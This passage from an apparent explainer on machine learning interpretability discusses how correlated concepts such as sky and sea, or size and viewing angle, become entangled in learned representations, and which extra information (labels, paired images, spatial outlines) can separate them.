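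One experiment used a dataset of simple 3D scenes in which an object's size was made to correlate with the viewing angle. The table shows how hard it was to separate the two properties in the model's learned representation, with higher scores meaning greater difficulty.

| Correlation in the training images | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
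| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

Only the correlated pair became more entangled. The effect was smaller in two other datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

Träuble and colleagues also prove that the training objective can favour entanglement. These models assume that the numbers in the list vary independently. If one number controlled sky and another controlled sea in the invented collection, the model would generate sea without sky in 10% of its images (0.2 × 0.5), but the true share is 2%. A model that mixes sky and sea in its numbers can therefore match the photographs better than one that keeps them separate.

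Even so, an entangled model could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle it had never seen. Mixing two properties in the same numbers doesn't necessarily prevent a network from representing one without the other.

A little extra information greatly reduced the entanglement. Correcting a trained model with labels for 100 images lowered the strongest entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Another method trained a model on pairs of images that differed in one property, without labels showing which one. This often separated the properties completely, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. Neighbouring video frames could provide similar pairs for sky and sea if clouds moved while the water stayed calm.

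### Concepts that never appear apart

All of these methods need some images in which one concept appears without the other. Suppose every photograph contained either both sky and sea or neither. The two sets of labels would be identical, so the same method would give both concepts the same vector, and erasing one would erase the other. Reweighting would fail because there would be no images of one without the other to give more weight. Collecting more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help.

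If sky and sea always appeared together, we could measure only their combined effect on the activations. If images with both differed from images with neither by (1, 1), sky could contribute (1, 0) and sea (0, 1), or sky could contribute (1.2, 0.6) and sea (−0.2, 0.4). Each pair adds up to (1, 1), and the two vectors in each pair are perpendicular, so even the penalty used in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* wouldn't help us determine which pair is correct.

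Separating the concepts therefore requires an assumption or a different kind of information. Outlining each concept in the images would help with sky and sea, because they occupy different parts of a photograph even if they always appear together. This assumes that the activations at each position mainly describe that part of the image. Outlines wouldn't help with "red" and "triangle" if every triangle were red and nothing else was, because both would cover the same pixels. Pairs of images that differ in only one of the two properties wouldn't help either, because any such pair would include an image that breaks the correlation.

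What a network learns from such data depends on what is easiest to learn, as with the torus. Photographs with the same perfect correlation can't show whether it learned the right concept. Someone would have to make a green triangle or a red square and see how the network responds.

Sky and sea are easier to separate than some correlated concepts, since sky often appears over land and a photograph can show sea alone. The horizon is harder to separate from them because it exists only where they meet. Whole-image labels can't distinguish a layer that represents the horizon from one that just responds differently when sky and sea appear together.
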